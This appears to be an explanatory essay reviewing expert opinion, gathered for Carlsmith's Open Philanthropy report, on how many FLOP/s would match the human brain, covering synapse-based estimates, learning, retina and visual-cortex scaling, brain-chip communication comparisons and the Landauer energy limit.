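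Pearlmutter thought 100 FLOPs, doubled to allow for learning, sounded fairly reasonable overall. He also called 100 full-precision FLOPs "pretty pessimistic", since a synapse probably stores very little information, which a model could represent with a few bits. He thought 1 to 100 lower-precision operations was about right. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Blake Richards, September 20, 2019*, Richards found it reasonable to budget roughly one FLOP, possibly a bit more, plus an order of magnitude for learning.

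| Expert | Estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zador | 10¹⁰ neurons × 10³ connections × 1 spike per second | 10¹³ (his own total) |
| Richards | About 1 FLOP per spike through synapse, times ten for learning | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ |
| Marblestone | 10 to 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ |
| Pearlmutter | 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse, doubled for learning | 2 × 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁷ |
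| Kording, if neurons are simple | 10¹¹ neurons × 10³ synapses × 10 spikes per second | 10¹⁵ (his own total) |
| Kording, if neurons are complex | The same, times 10⁵ | 10²⁰ (his own total) |

Only Zador and Kording worked out totals themselves. Kording counted multiplications, which are close enough to FLOPs at this level of precision. The other totals are each expert's figure multiplied by Carlsmith's 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second, and those experts might have chosen a different firing rate.

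Zador and Kording both assume one operation per spike. Zador's figure of 10¹³ FLOP/s is a hundredth of Kording's 10¹⁵ because Zador counts only the cortex, which has a tenth as many neurons as Kording counts, and assumes a tenth of Kording's firing rate.

Kording's 10²⁰ reflects a disagreement about biology. He points out that neurons are very nonlinear and that the changes involved in learning probably depend on many factors spread across the cell, so a neuron might be equivalent to a three-layer artificial network that trains itself internally. He doesn't commit to either figure and thinks it's unclear where the brain lies between the extremes.

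According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Eric Jonas thought any estimate of the brain's computational power would have error bars of something like ten orders of magnitude. If the central estimate were 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for example, the true figure could be anywhere from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰. He considered FLOP/s a fine unit because other uncertainties are so much larger than any problem with the unit.

Larson went further. In Open Philanthropy's notes, he thinks there isn't enough evidence to conclude anything, and he isn't sure the estimates meet anything like the usual statistical standard of a p-value below 0.05. That standard is sensible for a scientific paper, but Carlsmith wanted to know how to bet now, and a funder also takes a risk by waiting for significance.

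The agreement among the others is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. Pearlmutter was responding to a one-FLOP model that Carlsmith suggested, and Marblestone's and Carlsmith's high estimates both rely on Sarpeshkar. The older literature adds little support. Carlsmith lists nine estimates from 1989 to 2017 that multiply synapses by firing rates and range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷. He notes that they differ mainly in their inputs, so if the basic approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

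### How much does learning add?

The estimate should include learning because picking up a new skill is one of the tasks a brain can do. The experts disagreed about how the brain learns, but most of the methods they discussed would take about the same amount of compute.

Most artificial neural networks learn by backpropagation. After the network produces an output, the algorithm works backward through the connections to calculate how each weight affected the error, then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so learning roughly doubles the computation required. Kording and Pearlmutter both used this factor of two. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Pearlmutter's reason was that people know such algorithms work in large systems and have put effort into making them efficient.

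Other rules are simpler. A synapse might get stronger whenever the neurons on both sides of it are active and dopamine has been present in the last few seconds. Eliasmith often uses a similar rule in his simulations. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, it takes three to five operations per synapse per update, so the total depends on how often the updates happen.

Zador expects a small number of FLOPs per spike to be enough for learning and is skeptical of proposals that the brain uses backpropagation. Marblestone suspects that dendrites implement something like it. This dispute makes little difference to the FLOP/s figure, because Marblestone expects either kind of learning rule to stay within an order of magnitude or two of an estimate based on one FLOP per spike.

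The brain would need far more FLOP/s if it learned with second-order methods. Backpropagation uses only the slope of the error, or how fast the error changes as a weight changes. Second-order methods also use the curvature, or how that slope changes. Richards thinks they are arguably much better, but the computation for each learning step grows much faster than the network does. With 10¹⁴ synapses, just listing how every weight interacts with every other would take 10²⁸ numbers. Carlsmith had not heard anyone argue that the brain uses such methods. Christiano thought it extremely implausible given the brain's physiology, and Marblestone had seen no proposals for how it could work.

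The brain could also learn with less computation than backpropagation requires, by making random changes and keeping those that lead to a reward. But this method takes longer as the network grows. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Richards doubts that it explains human learning, because people learn many tasks that didn't exist during human evolution, and learn them from comparatively little data.

More worryingly, synapses might do much more than store a weight. Richards mentions the post-synaptic density, a structure full of molecular machinery on the receiving side of a synapse. In principle, modeling it could take many orders of magnitude more computation per synapse. Researchers can't yet track the molecules precisely enough to know what they do. Interfering with them changes how synapses learn, but Richards says this isn't much evidence that they compute anything. Their main function might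 be to maintain a single weight, which is itself hard for a biological system.

Jonas is less willing to assume that the mechanisms are ordinary. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he has heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much information a neuron can store. He mentions research into whether cells store some of it in DNA, and thinks that molecular storage would change estimates by multiple orders of magnitude. He considers learning even more uncertain than firing decisions.

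Carlsmith found one model that gives complex synapses a clear purpose. If synaptic weights change easily, new memories overwrite old ones, but if they barely change, the brain can't learn. Benna and Fusi proposed in 2016 that each synapse has several internal variables that change at different speeds, which might solve this problem. Carlsmith guesses, very loosely, that their model would take 2 to 30 times as much computation as storing one number per synapse, so at least this explanation for complex synapses fits within the margin in his estimate.

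Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse for learning, though he thinks the true figure could be below 1 because many of the changes are slow. In adult mice, for example, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, appear or disappear over two weeks. He calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method, but he doesn't expect a higher figure just because he can't rule one out.

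### Glia, gap junctions and other signals

Neurons also influence each other through neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that can change how whole groups of cells behave. Zador thinks these may be very important to how a model works but won't add much computation. A signal sent to many cells at once takes fewer bits to specify than a separate message to each cell, and a slow signal needs fewer updates. Some of these signals are very slow. For example, Carlsmith cites an estimate that a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of neuropeptides, one kind of signaling molecule.

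Carlsmith put the argument about slowness to Eve Marder, who didn't accept it. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, she thinks fast and slow processes constantly affect each other, on timescales from milliseconds to hours. A modeler could work out what state a neuromodulator puts a circuit in and then simulate only the fast activity, but this treats the circuit as stationary, which it never is on the slower timescale. She thinks neuroscientists got used to separating timescales partly because early computers couldn't simulate long periods in small enough steps. She also notes that a neuromodulator spreads further when neurons release more of it, so a single number for the whole brain won't capture its effects.

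It's unclear how much this would raise the figure. Marder mentions that the crab's circuit has about 30 neuromodulators. Suppose a model tracked 30 separately at each of 10¹¹ neurons and updated every value each millisecond. At one FLOP per update, this would require 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, within Carlsmith's range. Doing the same at every synapse would require at least 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, well above that range. Her objection therefore matters most if the slow signals differ from one synapse to the next.

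Marblestone raises the related problem that even if a synapse changes slowly, it might have to do a lot of fast computation each time a spike arrives, to mark itself for a change that happens much later.

Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells, and there are about as many of them as neurons. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Kording says that including them would double the estimate, which matters little because the estimate is probably already off by many orders of magnitude. Zador thinks glia are unlikely to matter for computation. Marblestone disagrees, citing research in which glia in zebrafish accumulated evidence that influenced the fish's behavior, but he sees no sign that they would change the total by orders of magnitude. Carlsmith adds that, by one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which would be odd if glia did most of the computation.

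Electric fields are easier to leave out of the estimate. Active neurons create weak fields that can affect their neighbors, but these seem to change a neuron's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, and a resting neuron needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to fire. Pearlmutter thinks the fields would take little compute to model even if they mattered, because one number could describe the field at thousands of synapses.

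The argument about slow and diffuse signals doesn't apply to gap junctions, which directly connect two cells and pass electrical signals in a fraction of a millisecond. Pearlmutter and Eliasmith both thought gap junctions would add little, mainly because there are few of them. However, Eliasmith noted that a model would update a gap junction at every time step, not just when a spike arrives. Carlsmith calculates that with steps of one millisecond and about one spike per second, gap junctions would need to be around 1,000 times rarer than ordinary synapses to avoid dominating the computation. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Larson also suggests that gap junctions could produce nearly chaotic activity, which tends to take a lot of computation to simulate.

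Carlsmith's best guess is that none of these mechanisms meaningfully raises the total. He bases this mostly on his impression that computational neuroscientists treat them as secondary, though he acknowledges that their view could come from outdated assumptions or from what experiments can measure. As with firing decisions, few of the comments behind this impression are public.

### How the report and a later essay described the experts

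Carlsmith writes that "various experts are sympathetic" to estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and that others are more skeptical. The conversation notes are consistent with this. Zador, Richards, Marblestone and Pearlmutter gave figures in or very near that range. Kording gave one figure inside it and one far above it, and Jonas and Larson doubted that anyone could be so precise.

Scott Alexander's 2022 essay about Cotra's forecast, *Biological Anchors*, brought the range to a wider audience and made the experts' agreement sound stronger. Alexander wrote that Carlsmith had reached this range partly because it was "the number given by most experts", but most of the experts in the published notes didn't give a number.

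Alexander also wrote that the brain probably "uses" this many FLOP/s, while Carlsmith estimated how many would be enough to match it. Alexander's summary of the arithmetic, 10¹⁵ synapses with one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, gives only 10¹⁵. It leaves out the lower synapse count and firing rate that lower the estimate to 10¹³, and the allowance of 100 FLOPs per spike that raises it to 10¹⁷.

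## What did the experts say about estimates that do not start from neurons?

Carlsmith uses his other three methods mostly as checks on the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s he gets from spikes and synapses. Scaling up from the retina or the visual cortex gives 10¹² to 10²⁰, depending on how you do it. Comparing how much information brains and chips move suggests about 10¹⁴. The brain's energy supply suggests a ceiling of roughly 10²¹ to 10²², the figure several experts were confident about.

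### Scaling up from the retina

The retina is the sheet of cells at the back of the eye that turns light into neural signals and does some early processing. Its output comes from about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Researchers can control the light that goes in and record the spikes that come out, so they understand the retina better than most of the brain.

Hans Moravec estimated the retina's computation from his experience with robot vision. He treated the retina as detecting edges and motion, and found that a computer needed about 100 calculations for each detection. He allowed each ganglion cell ten detections per second:

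10⁶ ganglion cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

This leaves out other things the retina does, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different light levels.

Newer estimates come from neural networks that predict the spikes of ganglion cells. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* describes a three-layer network from Baccus's lab that takes in a film clip of 50 by 50 pixels and needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict one cell. About 95% of this computation is in the first layer, which many cells can share, so predicting 2,500 cells takes only slightly more. This is about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, or 10¹³ for the retina. A network that Batty and colleagues published in 2017 gives 10¹⁴ for the retina, if each cell needs its own network.

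Carlsmith says he is unsure how many cells should share a network. The number matters a lot because without any sharing, Baccus's network would need 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the retina alone.

The next step is to multiply by how much bigger the brain is, which depends on what you measure:

| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From Baccus's 10¹³ | From Batty's 10¹⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
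| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |

Carlsmith suspects the networks use more computation than the retina's job requires. He would be surprised if the functions Moravec left out multiplied the total by 10,000 or more. He also notes that an image classifier can process ten much larger color pictures per second using about half the FLOP/s of Baccus's network. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Baccus expects his network could be simpler if it included some of the retina's nonlinear mechanisms.

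### Does the retina stand for the rest of the brain?

Meister and Baccus were more satisfied with current models of the retina than Chichilnisky was, partly because Chichilnisky set a stricter standard. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019*, models can explain about 80% of the variance in the retina's response to natural scenes, and simple one-compartment neurons are enough to predict its spikes. Artificial retinas work very badly, but Meister blames the connection to the optic nerve, not the computation. Baccus thinks researchers are close to full models of the response to natural scenes. The correlation between his network's predictions and a cell's response is 85% to 90% as high as the correlation between the cell's own responses to repeated showings.

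Chichilnisky thinks researchers are not that close to reproducing the retina's code, by which he means every spike in every condition. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, his lab has recorded from about 500,000 ganglion cells, and he thinks even this may not be enough data. Baccus acknowledges that his lab had not really tested the network in dim light or checked whether it captures correlations between cells. He also says a model could score well overall and still miss a tiger hiding in the bushes.

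Chichilnisky is nonetheless willing to generalize. He considers the retina a very reasonable "null hypothesis" for the brain because, in his experience, findings about the retina turn up in the brain 20 to 40 years later. He acknowledges that he is biased as a retina expert. Meister sees nothing especially simple about the retina, which probably has a hundred cell types, and is sympathetic to scaling up from it to put an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating the brain. He expects AI to need less, because the brain uses huge numbers of noisy neurons to represent a single variable. Meister hadn't done the calculation, but multiplying the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes arrive seemed roughly right to him. That is Carlsmith's mechanistic method, so Meister's support for scaling up adds little independent evidence.

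Baccus's answer was "maybe". Neurons in the cortex can have tens of thousands of inputs, and the cortex has much more feedback between regions than the retina does. If feedback makes the exact timing of spikes important, a model like his, which averages over 10 milliseconds, might not be good enough.

According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Larson resisted this idea because other parts of the brain have different cells, circuits and functions, so he thinks it is safer to assume that they compute in more complex ways than the retina. Nothing about the retina can rule this out. One difference Carlsmith takes especially seriously is that the retina probably changes much less with experience than the rest of the brain. Even if Larson is wrong, the method can't give a precise answer while estimates for the retina itself differ by a factor of 100,000.

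### What does the visual cortex do?

The second version of the functional method compares the visual cortex with networks that classify images. Carlsmith starts from EfficientNet-B2, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct label is among its top five choices about 95% of the time, which is roughly human level. It needs 10⁹ FLOPs per photograph. People can recognize about ten images per second, so the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that rate.

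He then has to guess how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes to this kind of task, and how much more computation a network would need to do it as well as people do. In his middle case, the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and a fully human-level network needs 100 times as much computation. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain. Other guesses give figures from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He calls the numbers "very made-up".

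The comparison has some support, because networks trained to classify images can predict about half of the explainable variance in the spiking of neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex (V1), where the cortex begins processing visual input. But according to Open Philanthropy's notes, Kording isn't impressed by this kind of result. He says you can describe half the variance in your computer's transistors just by knowing it's off at night. He thinks researchers are giving up the traditional view that each brain area does one simple job, because they keep finding the same signals everywhere. V1, for instance, carries information about movement and expectations. People also use vision to judge things like whether they can grasp a water bottle, and there are too many of these judgments to define the task in advance.

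Kording also gave an argument for the functional method. He said that roughly half of the brain's hardware processes vision, and that computers can already do a lot of vision with little compute. If the other half isn't much harder, today's hardware might be enough for everything the brain does. He offered this as a low-end estimate and noted that learning might be the part that takes a lot of compute.

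Jonas was fairly confident that the visual system does not sort objects into a fixed number of categories. He added that much simpler algorithms classify objects quite well, so it's hard to tell how much computation the task takes. A piece of cortex could also have several orders of magnitude more capacity than its task needs. Marblestone suggested other things the visual cortex might be doing, such as predicting future inputs and rewards. He considered any estimate from this comparison highly uncertain.

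Jonas and Chichilnisky also doubted that the networks saw the way people do. Chichilnisky mentioned that changes invisible to a person could make a network label a school bus an ostrich. AI vision has improved a great deal since these conversations in 2019 and early 2020, though it was still a weak point of the best models in late 2026. Better models make it easier to estimate how much computation human-level vision takes, but not what share of the brain does the same job.

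That second problem bothered Carlsmith most. He compares it to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" He gives the functional method less weight than the mechanistic one because he is uncertain what the visual cortex does, how far the retina resembles the rest of the brain, and how much computation would fully replicate either. He still takes the visual cortex figures as weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ isn't much too low. To get substantially above that range, you have to suppose that matching just 1% of V1 would take about 1,000 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. The retina networks suggest higher numbers, but he considers them even weaker evidence.

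### Comparing the brain with a chip

Christiano suggested starting from the brain's internal communication, because it may be easier to measure than computation. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he assumes that each neuron spikes about once per second and that the timing of a spike matters to the millisecond. There are then 1,000 possible times for each spike, so it carries about 10 bits. A microsecond's precision would only double this. He combined this figure with estimates of the total length of the brain's axons and dendrites, and compared the result with a V100 graphics processor:

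| | Human brain | V100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-distance communication | 10⁹ bytes per second | 3 × 10¹¹ bytes per second |
| Short-distance communication | 10¹¹ bytes per second | 10¹² bytes per second |
| Computation | unknown | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |

Long distance means across the whole brain, or traffic off the chip. Short distance means among about ten million nearby neurons, or traffic between the chip and its memory.

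The V100 moves 10 to 300 times as much information as the brain. Christiano argues that if two computers are comparable in one respect and you know nothing about how they compare in other respects, your median guess should be that they are comparable in those too. By this reasoning, the brain would need about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

The weak step is inferring computation from communication, because designers can choose very different balances between the two. Christiano notes that traditional processors do less computation for each byte they move than graphics processors do, so comparing the brain with a traditional processor would give a much lower estimate of its computation. We also know more about the brain than how much it communicates. Carlsmith points out that it runs on 20 watts, compared with 300 for a V100, and that it has far more memory if each synapse stores about 5 bits (thousands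 of times more, by my arithmetic). Carlsmith didn't vet Christiano's communication figures, and included the method mostly to prompt further work.

### The energy ceiling

Landauer's principle is that erasing one bit of information requires at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, Riedel says the principle follows almost trivially from basic thermodynamics. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in, and total entropy never falls. Erasing a bit leaves a computer with fewer possible states, so its surroundings must gain entropy, and the temperature determines how much energy that takes.

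The brain runs at about 310 kelvin and uses at most about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits erased per second

Carlsmith rounded this to 10²² when he asked the experts about it. The figure errs on the high side because it is calculated as if the brain used all of its energy for computation, while rough estimates suggest that 40% goes to other tasks.

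An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and produces one, so with 8-bit numbers it erases at least 8 bits. A conventional computer running on the brain's energy budget and at its temperature could therefore do at most about 10²¹ FLOP/s. But the brain may not do anything like a FLOP, so that figure limits the FLOP/s needed to match the brain only if we also assume that the brain doesn't get many FLOPs' worth of useful work out of each bit it erases.

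Riedel, Wolpert and Frank all accepted the limit on erasures, some more firmly than others. Riedel was very convinced by it. Frank, who works on low-energy computing at Sandia National Laboratory, found it reasonable. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020*, Wolpert considered it legitimate only as a first pass and thought a rigorous version would require a large research project. The original principle covers a simple case, while the brain constantly takes in new inputs and does many computations at once.

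They differed more on the step to FLOP/s. Riedel thought it very unlikely that you need more than one FLOP per erased bit, provided that a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation with modest overhead. He would be shocked if it couldn't. His reason was that the brain has to throw away a lot of information. When a rock flies at your head, for example, trillions of photons bounce off it, and the brain has to reduce them to a choice between dodging left and right. Wolpert expected the limit to be a substantial overestimate of the brain's computation, but warned that imitating its biochemistry in silicon could add substantial overhead. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020*, Frank was reluctant to estimate the required computing power because he isn't a neuroscientist.

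Kaplan was the most dismissive of high estimates. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, he thinks the brain's computation is almost certainly many orders of magnitude below the limit. He compares calculating this limit to using the world's population to cap the number of fraudulent votes in a US election. He expects computing systems to erase roughly one bit per operation, and thinks most of the brain's computation is visible as information passing between synapses.

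### Could the brain avoid erasing bits?

A computation is logically reversible if you can work out its inputs from its outputs. Addition isn't, because many pairs of numbers have the same sum, but it becomes reversible if you keep one of the original numbers. In theory, a computer can do any computation reversibly. It saves its intermediate results and later undoes them by running the steps backward, instead of erasing them. Riedel cites a 1989 method by Charles Bennett that makes a computation only about two or three times slower.

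Wolpert doesn't think storing information instead of erasing it gets around Landauer's principle if you want to use the computer again. He says you would then have to erase everything you stored, as well as the old input, which would cancel the energy savings. Riedel is skeptical of objections based on inputs and outputs, because most interesting computations use far more memory for intermediate steps. Christiano agrees with Riedel. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he believes good enough hardware could perform extremely complex computations with almost no erasures, so the principle by itself doesn't limit the FLOP/s needed to match the brain.

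Larson was unpersuaded by the limit for a similar reason. He said the brain might contain computational processes that don't erase bits. Christiano agrees that the principle doesn't rule this out, but he thinks other facts about the brain make it extremely unlikely.

The brain's machinery wastes a lot of energy. Reversible computing saves energy only if the hardware also loses almost none as heat, and Kaplan thinks big, warm things are unlikely to lose so little heat. Neurons rely on diffusion, which always increases entropy, and they spend energy making signals strong enough to stand out from noise. Carlsmith estimates that a typical spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times kT.

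Christiano's own argument uses ATP, the molecule that supplies most of the energy for a cell's activities. Carlsmith estimated for him that the brain uses at most about 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second. Christiano would be extremely surprised if the brain got more useful computation from one molecule than engineers get from a FLOP, and is very confident that 10²⁰ FLOP/s is enough. He would bet that it takes at least ten molecules to match one FLOP, which would lower the limit to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Even at that limit, the brain would be millions of times more energy-efficient than a V100.

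Frank is less certain. He thinks some chemical reactions in the brain could be close to reversible and play a role in computation, perhaps in gradual changes related to learning, but that there is no positive evidence either way. He initially assumes they would have only a small effect on the computation needed to simulate the brain, but he isn't confident about this.

### What the report took from the limit

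The conversations support Carlsmith's judgment that matching the brain is unlikely to require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. Kaplan, Riedel and Christiano were all confident that the brain performs no more than about one FLOP per bit it erases, a view they could reach without settling how much detail a model neuron needs. Carlsmith largely defers to their judgment, and he notes that most of his other estimates are also below 10²¹. Kording's high estimate of 10²⁰ would be below it as well.

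He doesn't consider the method airtight. He is most persuaded by arguments about how much energy the brain's mechanisms waste. These barely depend on Landauer's principle, so there is no special reason to set the limit at exactly one FLOP per kT ln 2. The choice of limit matters for the seven-layer imitation of a neuron, which would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain. Landauer's principle allows for a brain that needs that much, while Christiano's ATP argument implies that a twentieth of it would be enough.
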